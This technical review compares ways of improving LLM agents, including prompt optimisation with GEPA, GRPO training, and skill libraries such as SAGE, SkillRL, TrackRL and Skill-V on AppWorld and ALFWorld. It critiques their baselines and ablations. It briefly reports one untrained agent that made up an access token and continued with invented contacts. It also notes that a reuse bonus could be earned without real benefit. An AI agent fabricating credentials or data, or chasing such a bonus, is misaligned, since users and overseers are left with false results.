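GRPO did surprisingly poorly on some of the other benchmarks, gaining one point on HotpotQA and losing one on IFBench after 24,000 rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and combined the gradients from 20 steps before each update. If these were the same steps as the 500 in each training run, the weights changed only 25 times. They did try several settings by hand, and they found a similar gap when they trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer. Even so, GRPO's results in the table may be partly due to too little training.

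The two methods also received different information. On HotpotQA, GEPA's feedback listed the relevant documents that the pipeline had yet to find, while GRPO received only a score. GEPA's main advantage is that it can use such feedback, which plain GRPO can't. But a developer could give GRPO some of the same information by rewarding each relevant document the pipeline finds, and the experiment doesn't test this.

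Prompts can also move between models. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. A developer cannot copy Qwen3-8B's weight changes into GPT-4.1 Mini.

### Why text can teach quickly

When an agent rarely succeeds, a reward of 0 or 1 provides very little information about how to improve. The 3B model began GRPO with a 4 percent success rate on Two Body Problem. At that rate, a rollout's outcome provides about a quarter of a bit of information on average, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. In most groups of four, every rollout would fail, giving GRPO no signal.

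A description of the same failure can show what to change. If the green ball lands at 4.78 and the target is at 3.50, the throw was 1.28 units too long. An LLM can already infer that the next throw should be weaker, so it doesn't need hundreds of attempts to learn this. Once the evolver writes the lesson down, every later attempt can use it, whereas a GRPO update usually changes the model's probabilities only slightly.

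A quick gain from optimising a prompt may have little to do with better reasoning. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 85.2 to 90.8 percent. The new prompt told the model to give only the final answer in a box, without the explanation it had been adding after its reasoning. Its answers became much shorter, and the average response time fell by 30 percent. This is useful for a deployed system, but it improves the presentation of answers more than the mathematics. The result comes from a single optimisation run.

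### Where text stops helping

Written lessons take up room in the prompt, and GEPA has no retriever to select the relevant ones. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested GEPA on two successive sets of command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, mostly lessons named after individual tasks. Some of the text was specific to the first set, and the prompt transferred badly to the second. A skill library can keep such lessons out of unrelated tasks if it retrieves well. In HExA's tests, Qwen2.5-7B had a 9.3 percent success rate on Two Body Problem when given skills from the wrong level, compared with 12.0 percent with no skills.

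The model must also be able to follow the text. With HExA, Qwen2.5-7B solved 82.7 percent of Down to Earth and 50.0 percent of Two Body Problem, far more than the 3B model did. Each model wrote its own skills, so the larger one may have written better skills, followed them better, or both.

Instructions can also narrow what a model does without making it much stronger. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) uses GEPA to improve Qwen3-8B at tic-tac-toe. In 200 games against a rule-based opponent, the original model played 96 different move sequences, but with GEPA's best prompt it played only 6. Its rating rose modestly but stayed well below that of one of the simple programs used for comparison. The paper concludes that further progress would require changing the weights.

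Researchers have begun to test the two methods with larger budgets. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) compares several ways of learning in text on simulated websites and allows each one 5,000 rollouts per site, which is meant to be enough for all of them to plateau. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with reinforcement learning for up to 1,500 steps and compared this with GEPA alone and with a combination of the two. The team, which includes GEPA's first author, Agrawal, says that changing the prompt "cannot by itself typically match" the gains from changing the weights, a more cautious position than the GEPA paper's.

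In the combined method, GEPA first finds several prompts that work well on different problems. The model then trains for six steps with those prompts, and the cycle repeats. The method matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in a third of the training steps on two tasks, a harder version of HoVer and predicting the output of code. On mathematics it took about 70 percent of the steps. These counts overstate the saving because they don't include the rollouts GEPA uses between training steps.

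Tiwari and colleagues fitted curves to the scores during training to estimate where each method would level off. The combination's estimated ceiling was 47.4 percent on code, compared with 43.0 for reinforcement learning alone, 49.2 compared with 46.4 on mathematics, and 25.0 compared with 17.3 on HoVer. These estimates partly extrapolate beyond the end of training. If they are roughly right, prompts can improve the final result of training as well as its speed.

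Training a model's weights on one task can also make it harder to train on another. When Tiwari and colleagues took a model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning alone and trained it on HoVer, its accuracy dropped to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there. A model trained with the combined method learned HoVer about as well as the original model did. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, which held some of the task-specific lessons, so the weights stayed closer to their original values.

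## SAGE on AppWorld

SAGE (Skill Augmented GRPO for self-Evolution), by Wang, Yan and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to write its own skill library, rewarding it for functions that it can reuse in its next task. On AppWorld, the trained agent beat GRPO without a library by 2.8 percentage points on single tasks and by 8.9 points on sets of three similar tasks. Almost all of the gain on single tasks comes from the model's weights, while about two thirds of the gain on sets depends on the stored functions.

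### Tasks in sets of three

AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Spotify, Gmail, Amazon and the payment app Venmo, with about 100 fictional users. The agent writes Python code that operates the apps through 457 APIs, which are commands that other programs can call. *ProST* (2025) reports that the average task takes 9.8 API calls and about 50 lines of code.

The 750 tasks come from 250 scenarios of three tasks each. Tasks in the same scenario have similar instructions but involve different simulated users. In one scenario, the first task is to send a phone message asking any of the user's parents and siblings without a Venmo account to get one. The second task is the same, but for siblings and roommates.

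Each task has human-written tests that check the final state of the apps, so an agent can use any method that produces the right result. Task completion is the percentage of tasks that pass all their tests. Scenario completion is the percentage of scenarios in which all three tasks pass. An agent that solved two of the three tasks in every scenario would score 67 percent on task completion and 0 percent on scenario completion.

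The main test split, Test-Normal, has 168 tasks in 56 scenarios, so each scenario accounts for 1.8 percentage points. Test-Challenge has 417 tasks in 139 scenarios and requires the Amazon and Gmail apps, which the agent doesn't encounter in training.

### Writing functions for the next task

SAGE's agent writes functions during a task, as DynaSaur's does, rather than afterwards, as in Agent Skill Induction. Wang and colleagues avoided a separate writing stage because it would lengthen already long trajectories and require the agent to learn two different activities.

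The prompt requires the agent to write general functions, such as `spotify_get_songs_by_genre` instead of `get_pop_songs`. Each function must do more than call a single API. Unlike Voyager's skills, it may not call other functions from the library, which rules out some useful combinations but also keeps a bug in one function from spreading to others.

In training, the agent works through chains of two tasks from the same scenario. It starts the first task with an empty library and the second with the functions it wrote during the first. Eight copies of the agent go through each chain separately, so each starts the second task with its own library. Ordinary GRPO, by contrast, compares attempts that all start from the same prompt. In SAGE, an attempt at the second task can score badly because the functions were poor, even if the agent used them sensibly.

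In the Venmo scenario, the trained agent took 14 steps on the first task and wrote five functions, including one that finds contacts by their relationship to the user. It solved the second task by calling the five functions in order. Before reinforcement learning, the agent had written `get_family_members_without_venmo`, which didn't work for roommates, and it failed both tasks. Wang and colleagues picked these runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show how often training produces more general functions.

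### The skill-integrated reward

Let r₁ and r₂ be the shares of tests the agent passes in the first and second tasks. Let s₁ and s₂ be 1 if it passes all the tests in that task and 0 if not, and let u be 1 if it uses a function from the first task in the second. The rewards for the two tasks are

R₁ = r₁ + s₁ × s₂ × u

R₂ = r₂ + s₂ × u

There is also a penalty of 1 for ending a task with a response that contains no code. Leaving that aside, three cases look like this:

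| First task | Second task | Reuse | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | Solved | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Solved | Solved | No | 1 | 1 |
| Solved | Failed, with 60 percent of tests passed | Yes | 1 | 0.6 |

The agent can't collect the bonus by calling functions in a task it fails. But the bonus can give an ordinary success a negative advantage in GRPO. Suppose two of eight attempts at a chain end as in the first row, four as in the second and two as in the third. The mean reward for the first task is 1.25. SAGE only subtracts the mean, so the two attempts with successful reuse get an advantage of +0.75 and the other six get −0.25, although all eight solved the first task. On the second task the mean is 1.15, and the four attempts that solved it without reuse get −0.15.

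Training can therefore push the agent to use stored functions even when it does well without them. Zhu and colleagues leave such a bonus out of TrackRL because it may encourage reliance on skills instead of task completion. The bonus also doesn't depend on whether the reused function mattered, so calling a stored login function is enough to earn it.

Without the bonus, nothing that happens in the second task affects the reward for the first, so the agent has little direct reason to write functions with later tasks in mind. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the agent completed 69.8 percent of tasks and 55.4 percent of scenarios when rewarded for the tasks alone, and 72.0 and 60.7 percent with the skill-integrated reward, which adds the bonus. A bonus for solving both tasks, with or without reuse, gave 67.9 and 56.6 percent, and that agent used its library less than the one with no bonus.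 Wang and colleagues suspect that agents rarely reused functions early in training, so this bonus mostly reinforced solutions that didn't reuse functions.

Lengthening the chain to three tasks didn't help. The agent completed 70.6 percent of tasks and 54.8 percent of scenarios, and it generated 2,585 tokens per task instead of 1,475. This may be because the eight libraries diverge as the chain goes on, which makes the comparison between attempts noisier.

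### Results against GRPO and LOOP

The strongest earlier result with the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, came from LOOP (Leave-One-Out PPO), which doesn't use a skill library. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*. LOOP calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other attempts at the same task. In the apple example, with three successes in eight, a success gets 1 − 2/7, or about +0.71, instead of +0.625. All the advantages grow by a factor of 8/7, so this part of LOOP is nearly the same as GRPO without the standard deviation. LOOP also makes several updates from one batch of rollouts.

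LOOP's published results don't include steps or tokens, so Wang and colleagues trained their own GRPO baseline, which makes a single update per batch. The table gives the results on Test-Normal, with completion in percent.

| Agent | Tasks | Scenarios | Steps | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 39.2 ± 3.5 | 18.6 ± 2.0 | – | – |
| Prompted to use a library | 30.7 ± 3.1 | 19.6 ± 1.4 | 13.4 | 2,988 |
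| Library, after fine-tuning | 55.2 ± 1.5 | 41.7 ± 1.7 | 11.4 | 1,340 |
| LOOP, no library | 71.3 ± 1.3 | 53.6 ± 2.2 | – | – |
| GRPO, no library | 69.2 ± 2.7 | 51.8 ± 5.8 | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| SAGE | 72.0 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 1.5 | 12.1 | 1,475 |

The untrained model scored 8.5 points lower on tasks when asked to keep a skill library. In one run, it failed to log in to the phone app, made up an access token and carried on with invented contacts. Fine-tuning removed many of these errors, and reinforcement learning then raised scores by another 17 points on tasks and 19 on scenarios.

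SAGE's 8.9-point lead over GRPO on scenarios amounts to five scenarios out of 56. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores for their own agents over three test runs of one trained model, so the spreads leave out differences between training runs. Even so, GRPO's scenario score has a spread of 5.8 points. LOOP's scenario score is slightly higher than GRPO's and less noisy. SAGE leads LOOP by 7.1 points on scenarios but only 0.7 on tasks.

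The pattern is different on Test-Challenge:

| Agent | Tasks | Scenarios | Steps | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 21.0 ± 1.4 | 7.5 ± 1.2 | – | – |
| Prompted to use a library | 15.3 ± 1.7 | 7.0 ± 1.2 | 18.7 | 4,803 |
| Library, after fine-tuning | 37.2 ± 1.2 | 20.9 ± 1.8 | 16.2 | 1,909 |
| LOOP, no library | 45.7 ± 1.3 | 26.6 ± 1.5 | – | – |
| GRPO, no library | 40.7 ± 1.5 | 26.9 ± 1.5 | 21.9 | 5,211 |
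| SAGE | 50.1 ± 2.0 | 32.4 ± 3.7 | 17.3 | 1,807 |

On this split, SAGE leads GRPO by 9.4 points on single tasks, a larger lead than on scenarios. The library may be more useful with unfamiliar apps, because an agent that has worked out how to search a mailbox doesn't have to work it out again. But LOOP scores five points higher than the GRPO baseline on these tasks, so SAGE's lead over LOOP is only about half as large. Wang and colleagues didn't test SAGE with an empty library on this split, so it's unknown how much of the lead comes from the library.

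### What the stored functions add

On Test-Normal they did run that test. The agent could still write functions within a task but couldn't carry them to the next one.

| Agent | Library | Tasks | Scenarios | Steps | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Yes | 30.7 ± 3.1 | 19.6 ± 1.4 | 13.4 | 2,988 |
| Prompted | Empty | 34.7 ± 3.0 | 14.9 ± 3.1 | 16.4 | 3,704 |
| Fine-tuned | Yes | 55.2 ± 1.5 | 41.7 ± 1.7 | 11.4 | 1,340 |
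| Fine-tuned | Empty | 54.8 ± 2.1 | 39.9 ± 2.2 | 13.5 | 1,611 |
| SAGE | Yes | 72.0 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 1.5 | 12.1 | 1,475 |
| SAGE | Empty | 71.4 ± 0.5 | 54.8 ± 0.8 | 16.0 | 1,937 |

SAGE leads GRPO by 8.9 points on scenarios. With an empty library, the lead falls to 3.0 points, so the other 5.9 depend on the stored functions. On single tasks, an empty library reduces the lead only from 2.8 points to 2.2.

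The 5.9-point gain from the library is the better-supported part of the result. The scores with and without the library come from the same weights, so luck in training can't explain the difference, and their spreads are small. The remaining 3.0 points are well within GRPO's spread of 5.8, and SAGE with an empty library is only 1.2 points ahead of LOOP.

With the library, SAGE completed hardly any more tasks, but more of its successes fell in the same scenarios. It completed about 121 of 168 tasks with the library and 120 without it, but about 34 scenarios with it and 31 without. Only about 19 of the tasks completed with the library were in scenarios that the agent left unfinished, compared with 28 without it. A likely reason is that a function that works in the first task of a scenario usually works in the other two as well, while a faulty one can make all three fail. This consistency is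 valuable to someone who needs a recurring job done reliably.

The library also cut steps by 3.9 and generated tokens by 462 per task, about 24 percent each. This agent writes functions whether or not it can keep them, so storing them adds few generated tokens. However, the count excludes the tokens the model reads, which include the stored functions in its prompt.

*SkillForge* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) later also reported a larger gain on scenarios than on tasks. The researchers trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on AppWorld with a library of text skills. Compared with GRPO, their method raised task completion from 17.9 to 23.8 percent and scenario completion from 3.6 to 14.3 percent. On a test set the size of Test-Normal, that would be ten more tasks and six more scenarios. The gain probably comes from a different source than SAGE's, because a stronger model, Qwen3-Max, wrote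 the skills from attempts made during training. The library seems to have helped on single tasks too, since removing it lowered Qwen3-4B's task completion from 44.6 to 34.5 percent.

### Claude's part in the result

Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned SAGE's model on 1,129 examples of a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2, solving training tasks in the same function-writing format. They kept a scenario's examples only if Claude had solved at least its first two tasks. The GRPO baseline in the main comparison started from the released model, without this fine-tuning.

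They then tried several other starting points for SAGE, and also trained the baseline from the fine-tuned model:

| Training | Starting point | Tasks | Scenarios | Steps | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Released model | 40.7 ± 2.3 | 25.6 ± 0.7 | 11.9 | 2,532 |
| SAGE | Fine-tuned on the model's own examples | 66.5 ± 1.6 | 53.6 ± 5.3 | 13.1 | 2,321 |
| SAGE | Trained with GRPO first | 68.3 ± 0.7 | 55.3 ± 3.8 | 16.0 | 2,556 |
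| SAGE | Fine-tuned on Claude's examples | 72.0 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 1.5 | 12.1 | 1,475 |
| GRPO, no library | Released model | 69.2 ± 2.7 | 51.8 ± 5.8 | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| GRPO, no library | Fine-tuned on Claude's examples | 66.1 ± 1.3 | 51.2 ± 0.8 | 12.8 | 1,284 |

Claude's examples alone don't explain SAGE's accuracy. GRPO did slightly worse when it started from the model fine-tuned on them, and SAGE's lead over GRPO grew to 5.9 points on tasks and 9.5 on scenarios.

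Without Claude's examples, SAGE doesn't clearly beat GRPO. Its best version with no outside data is 0.9 points behind GRPO on tasks and 3.5 ahead on scenarios, and both differences are within the spread of the GRPO scores. That version also had an extra round of GRPO training. Claude's examples seem to have taught the model how to work with a skill library, which it couldn't learn well from reinforcement learning alone. When training started from the released model, SAGE completed only 40.7 percent of tasks.

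The fine-tuned GRPO baseline isn't ideal either. It learned from examples in which Claude had a library, and then had to write a function for nearly every step with no chance of reusing it later. Wang and colleagues didn't train a fairer baseline that learned from Claude's solutions in the ordinary format before GRPO training.

Their fine-tuned baseline can still show whether training with a library improved the weights. SAGE and this baseline started from the same checkpoint and used the same prompt. When both are tested with an empty library, SAGE leads by 5.3 points on tasks and 3.6 on scenarios. The lead on tasks is several times the spread in either score. Some of SAGE's lead may come from its larger number of rollouts per training step or from how it sampled tasks, but the result suggests that practising on chains made the agent better even at tasks where it had no stored functions.

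The model learned to use fewer tokens mostly from Claude, not from the skill library. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues report that SAGE generates 59 percent fewer tokens than GRPO, a saving of 2,138 per task. With an empty library, SAGE still saves 1,676 tokens per task, or 78 percent of that amount. Fine-tuned GRPO, which has no library, generates fewer tokens than SAGE. Claude itself used 1,542 tokens per task on Test-Normal.

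### GRPO with more rollouts

A baseline can also be weak because it had too little training. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld with reinforcement learning alone, without a skill library or a teacher's examples. The model completed 86.9 percent of tasks and 80.4 percent of scenarios on Test-Normal, and 67.6 and 50.4 percent on Test-Challenge.

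Their main change was to use groups of 32 attempts per task instead of eight. If the agent's chance of success is p and the group has n attempts, the chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a hard task with p = 0.05, this probability is 34 percent with eight attempts and 81 percent with 32. When Pu and colleagues went back to groups of eight, task completion fell by 16.4 points, though that run also used a quarter as many rollouts. SAGE and its GRPO baseline both used groups of eight. The formula applies less directly to them because their reward gives partial credit, so two failed attempts can have different scores.

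Pu and colleagues' result isn't directly comparable to SAGE's. Their model is newer, although before training it completed only 32.4 percent of tasks, fewer than Qwen2.5-32B did with plain prompting. They let the agent take 100 turns for the headline scores. With the 50 turns used in training, it completed an average of 79.5 percent of tasks. They also used far more rollouts in training, about 259,000 (2,880 per step for 90 steps), compared with about 29,000 for SAGE's final model, which came from step 75 at 384 per step.

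With nine times as many rollouts, an agent without a library completed many more scenarios than SAGE did. A library may provide some of that consistency with fewer rollouts, but nobody has trained both kinds of agent on the same model with the same large number of rollouts.

### Finding functions without labels

SAGE's main results also rely on AppWorld's scenario labels, so the agent did not have to search for suitable functions. Wang and colleagues tested three ways of finding functions without the labels. The last row repeats the result with an empty library.

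| How the agent gets functions | Tasks | Scenarios | Steps | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario labels | 72.0 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 1.5 | 12.1 | 1,475 |
| Instructions with similar wording | 72.0 ± 2.0 | 60.1 ± 1.7 | 12.7 | 1,466 |
| Instructions with similar meaning | 69.6 ± 1.6 | 59.5 ± 2.2 | 11.8 | 1,335 |
| Search among all functions | 66.3 ± 0.7 | 56.0 ± 0.8 | 14.5 | 1,692 |
| None | 71.4 ± 0.5 | 54.8 ± 0.8 | 16.0 | 1,937 |

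Matching tasks by wording works almost as well as using the labels. This method finds the past task whose instruction shares the most pairs of neighbouring words with the new one and, if their similarity is at least 0.5, gives the agent the functions from that task. Ignoring punctuation, the two Venmo instructions share 14 of their 26 distinct word pairs, so their similarity is 0.54. But a user could also write "Ask my siblings and roommates to sign up for Venmo", which shares no word pair with the first instruction. The method works because AppWorld's scenarios reuse the same sentences, and real requests may vary more.

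Searching for functions by their own embeddings doesn't require tasks to have similar instructions. With the five best matches in its prompt, the agent's task completion rate was 5.1 percentage points lower than with an empty library, and its scenario completion rate was only 1.2 points higher. It had trained only with functions from the same scenario as the task, so it had little practice at ignoring unsuitable ones. Training with imperfect retrieval might help, but Wang and colleagues didn't try it.

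For an assistant that repeatedly gets the same few requests, such as sending a weekly message to a changing list of people, SAGE's library gives more consistent results with about a quarter fewer steps and generated tokens. For an assistant that gets varied requests and has to search a large library, the trained model did better on single tasks with the library empty, though it took a few more steps.

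## How much of SkillRL's gain comes from its library

In Xia and colleagues' experiments, SkillRL completed 89.9 percent of ALFWorld tasks, 12.3 points more than GRPO alone, but only SkillRL was fine-tuned before reinforcement learning. When Zhu and colleagues gave a smaller model the same fine-tuning before both methods, GRPO without a library did better than SkillRL. Agents trained with a library can still depend on it heavily, and some lose 10 to 20 points when tested without it.

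### Household tasks and online shopping

ALFWorld has six types of task: putting one object in a given place, putting two objects there, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away. There are 140 "seen" test games and 134 "unseen" ones, whose room layouts don't occur in training. The usual limit is 50 steps. Tasks with two objects are especially hard. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 33.4 percent of the tasks that involve just putting one object in place, but only 3.2 percent of those with two.

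In WebShop, the agent has to buy a product that fits a request, such as men's black slip-resistant work shoes in size 10, with a rubber sole, for less than $50. It can search or click. In an example run from Xia and colleagues, the agent searched for the main requirements and skipped a pair that cost $55.99. It opened a page with prices from $35.99 to $45.99, confirmed the rubber sole in the description, and chose the colour and size. The price changed to $38.99, and the agent bought the shoes. WebShop gives a score from 0 to 100, with partial credit for a product that meets some of the requirements. It separately measures the percentage of purchases that meet all of them, which is the WebShop figure used below.

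### How SkillRL trains an agent

First, o3 distils the untrained model's attempts into skills 10 to 20 times shorter than the original trajectories. The ALFWorld library starts with 12 general skills and 43 for specific task types. One general skill is to search every plausible surface once before returning to any. One skill for two-object tasks is to make sure the first object is secured before looking for the second.

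The next step is the cold start, which fine-tunes the model on worked examples from o3, 7,500 for ALFWorld and 2,400 for WebShop. In these examples, an agent reasons about the skills in its prompt and applies them. GRPO then trains the fine-tuned model further, with skills in every prompt. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its fine-tuned version, so that it doesn't lose the ability to use skills.

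Every five training steps, SkillRL tests the agent on validation tasks. If the agent solves fewer than 40 percent of the tasks of some type, o3 reads up to ten of the failures, along with the titles of the existing skills, and writes up to three new skills. By the end of training, the library has 20 general and 80 task-specific skills. If the final scores come from the same validation games, o3 wrote some of these skills after reading failures from the test itself.

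### Trained and frozen agents

The table shows success rates in percent with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Weights | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | Frozen | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| ReAct | Frozen | 31.2 | 19.5 |
| Reflexion | Frozen | 42.7 | 28.8 |
| ExpeL | Frozen | 46.3 | 11.2 |
| GRPO | Trained | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| Mem0 with GRPO | Trained | 54.7 | 37.5 |
| SimpleMem with GRPO | Trained | 62.5 | 46.9 |
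| SkillRL | Trained | 89.9 | 72.7 |

ReAct alternates reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds written reflections on failed attempts, and ExpeL collects lessons from many tasks. On ALFWorld, GRPO beat the best of these frozen agents by 31 points without storing any text. GRPO alone also beat Gemini-2.5-Pro by 17 points; Gemini scored 60.3 percent without training on the tasks. Training is therefore enough to explain why SkillRL's agent beat Gemini too, though Xia and colleagues take that result as a sign that skills can make up for a model's smaller size.

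Xia and colleagues claim in their abstract that SkillRL outperforms strong baselines by "over 15.3%", without naming a baseline. The figure doesn't match SkillRL's overall lead over GRPO, which is 12.3 points (15.9 percent in relative terms) on ALFWorld and 6.6 points on WebShop. SkillRL does lead GRPO by exactly 15.3 points on ALFWorld's heating tasks (90.0 compared with 74.7), but this may be a coincidence.

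### Why memory seemed to hurt GRPO

Mem0 and SimpleMem store compressed memories of past interactions. Combined with GRPO, they scored 23 and 15 points lower on ALFWorld than GRPO alone.

One possible reason is that the memories distracted the model. On WebShop, the frozen model succeeded on 2.0 percent of purchases with Mem0 and 7.8 percent without it. Xia and colleagues blame redundancy and noise in this kind of memory. Prompt length is probably not the main problem, because in a separate comparison SkillRL's prompts were only about 10 percent shorter than prompts with raw trajectories, which averaged about 1,450 tokens.

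The model may also need practice before it can use retrieved text. Without its cold start, SkillRL scored 65.2 percent on ALFWorld, close to SimpleMem's 62.5, even though it had skills from o3.

A third possibility is that memory did no harm and the runs were trained under different conditions. The scores for plain GRPO, ReAct and Reflexion come from an earlier paper by another group. Xia and colleagues' results table has no GRPO score from their own set-up, so a difference in prompts or training settings could explain some of the gap. If their set-up was less favourable to GRPO, SkillRL's lead might understate the benefit of its whole training process.

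### The missing experiment

Xia and colleagues removed parts of SkillRL one at a time:

| Version of SkillRL | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 89.9 | 72.7 |
| No new skills during training | 84.4 | 70.3 |
| No general skills | 76.8 | 61.4 |
| No cold start | 65.2 | 46.5 |
| Raw trajectories instead of skills | 61.7 | 50.2 |

Removing the cold start lowers SkillRL's score by 24.7 points on ALFWorld and 26.2 on WebShop, leaving it 12.4 and 19.6 points below the published GRPO scores.

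Measuring what the library adds requires an agent trained with the cold start and GRPO but no library. The version with raw trajectories can't serve as this baseline because it replaces the library with another kind of memory. Its low score shows that distilled skills worked better than raw records, but a prompt with no memory might have done so too.

The choice of teacher also mattered. When Qwen2.5-7B replaced o3 as its own teacher, its final score was 42.5 percent on ALFWorld and 19.6 percent on WebShop, well below plain GRPO. The teacher normally writes both the skills and the cold-start examples, so Qwen's examples may have hurt as much as its skills. Kimi-K2.5, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, did much better as its own teacher. Its ALFWorld score rose from 71.2 to 88.5 percent, and with o3's help it reached 91.4 percent. Xia and colleagues conclude that only a sufficiently strong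 model can write useful skills for itself. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't include Kimi-K2.5 trained without skills, so reinforcement learning may account for much of its gain.

### The same start for every method

Zhu and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-4B includes the missing agent. They tested GRPO, SkillRL, TrackRL and D2Skill, which evaluates retrieved skills as a bundle. Every method used 128 rollouts per training step. The table gives success rates in percent on ALFWorld's unseen rooms, with skills written by GPT-5.6-Luna.

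| Starting point | Training | With skills | Without skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | None | – | 27.6 |
| Released model | GRPO | – | 53.0 |
| Released model | SkillRL | 58.2 | 45.5 |
| Released model | D2Skill | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| Released model | TrackRL | 71.9 | 64.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | None | – | 40.3 |
| Fine-tuned model | GRPO | – | 91.8 |
| Fine-tuned model | SkillRL | 82.8 | 71.6 |
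| Fine-tuned model | D2Skill | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| Fine-tuned model | TrackRL | 97.7 | 95.3 |

SkillRL beat GRPO by 5.2 points when training started from the released model, but trailed it by 9.0 points when training started from the fine-tuned model. In the second comparison, SkillRL succeeded in 111 of the 134 games and GRPO in 123, a gap about twice the sampling error. In seen rooms, SkillRL was 2.2 points behind.

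Fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning with GRPO raised its initial score by 12.7 points and its final score by 38.8. Results on tasks with two objects suggest why the final gain was larger. The released model never solved one of these tasks in the seen rooms, so GRPO had few successes to learn from. The fine-tuned model solved 26.1 percent of them, and GRPO raised this to 82.6 percent. When GRPO started from the released model, it reached 37.5 percent.

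The same could have happened in Xia and colleagues' experiment. If the cold start helped their model even a third as much, it could account for the whole 12.3-point lead. A rival team's test can't show whether it did, because that test used a smaller model and a different teacher. Xia and colleagues' cold-start examples also taught the model how to apply skills, and more general demonstrations may be a poor substitute for them. Zhu and colleagues say they removed SkillRL's bonus for attempts that use skills, but Xia and colleagues describe a reward for success alone.

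On AppWorld, SkillRL's advantage over GRPO also nearly disappeared after fine-tuning. When both started from the released model, SkillRL completed 20.8 percent of normal test tasks and GRPO completed 15.5 percent. When both started from the fine-tuned model, SkillRL completed 30.9 percent and GRPO 30.4 percent. The SkillRL agent trained from the released model still completed 20.8 percent without its library, so its gain over GRPO was in the weights.

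### Estimating the effect of a single skill

TrackRL, which flips a coin in each attempt to decide whether to include a retrieved skill, did better than GRPO from both starts. For each group of attempts at a task, it calculates

d = (success rate with the skill) − (success rate without it)

and gives this difference a weight of

w = n₁n₀ / (n₁ + n₀)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of attempts with and without the skill. The estimate is the weighted average of d over many groups, and older groups gradually count for less because the model keeps changing.

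Suppose that, on one task, three of four attempts with a skill succeed, and one of four succeeds without it. Then d is 0.5 and w is 2. On another task, one of two attempts with the skill succeeds, and five of six succeed without it, so d is −0.33 and w is 1.5. Ignoring the age of the evidence, the combined estimate is (2 × 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.33)/3.5, or about 0.14. Two small groups are too few to trust, so TrackRL requires at least ten comparisons before it can reject a skill. One skill that stayed in the library had an estimated effect of 7 percentage points after 310 comparisons.

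TrackRL randomizes each skill separately, so a useless skill can't get credit merely because the retriever often selects it alongside a good one. The comparisons require no extra rollouts, since GRPO already makes several attempts at each task.

However, TrackRL's estimate can understate the value of skills that duplicate each other. Suppose either of two skills raises the success rate from 20 to 80 percent, and having both brings no further gain. When one is withheld, the other is still available in half of the attempts, so the success rate averages 50 percent. The estimated effect of each skill would then be 30 points, although removing both would lower the success rate by 60 points.

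When training started from the released model, skills for cleaning and heating tasks still raised success by about 10 and 9 points at the end of training. Skills for tasks with two objects had no measurable effect, and the agent's success on those tasks rose from 16 to 39 percent through reinforcement learning alone. SkillRL beat the published GRPO result on two-object tasks by 22.8 points, one of its largest leads, and Xia and colleagues credited the skills written for those tasks. The two libraries and models differ, but this is a good reason not to infer a skill's contribution from a method's score on the tasks that skill was written for.

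Estimating skills individually also improved the system overall. When Zhu and colleagues included or withheld all retrieved skills together, TrackRL's score in seen rooms fell from 78.1 to 61.7 percent, slightly above GRPO's 58.6.

### One policy with three libraries

*SKILL-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) held the trained weights fixed and changed only the library. Its system, Skill-V, gives each skill checks that a program can run on the agent's actions and observations. When the results of the checks don't match the outcome of a task, a language model can revise the skill. For example, an attempt that had collected only one of two objects passed the checks for a counting skill, and the revised checks count distinct objects. Skill-V keeps a revision only if it predicts the outcomes of past attempts at least as well as the old version. It writes and revises skills using training attempts,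 not validation failures.

The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned and then trained with GRPO while skills were in its prompt. At the end of training, the same policy had these success rates on ALFWorld:

| Library at test time | Success (percent) | Difference from no skills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.59 | – |
| Initial library | 88.99 | +10.40 |
| Evolved library | 95.30 | +16.71 |

The policy depends on having skills in its prompt, and the evolved library is more useful than the initial one. Part of that advantage may come from familiarity, because the policy trained most recently with the evolved library. The 78.59 percent score comes from this policy, which always trained with skills, so it does not measure GRPO trained without them.

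Ma and colleagues also trained agents with simpler versions of the system. An agent whose library never changed scored 73.4 percent, one that could add skills but not revise them scored 68.8, and one that could revise them only after failures scored 67.2. The full system scored 95.3 percent, but it made only ten revisions on ALFWorld, so its lead is weaker evidence for revising skills than it looks. In the fixed-policy test, the full system's policy scored 88.99 percent with the initial library, 15.6 points more than the policy that trained with that library throughout. Most of the 21.9-point gap between the full system and the agent with the unchanging library therefore comes from the weights, perhaps because updating the skills improved training or because one run went better than another. The evolved library adds the other 6.3 points.

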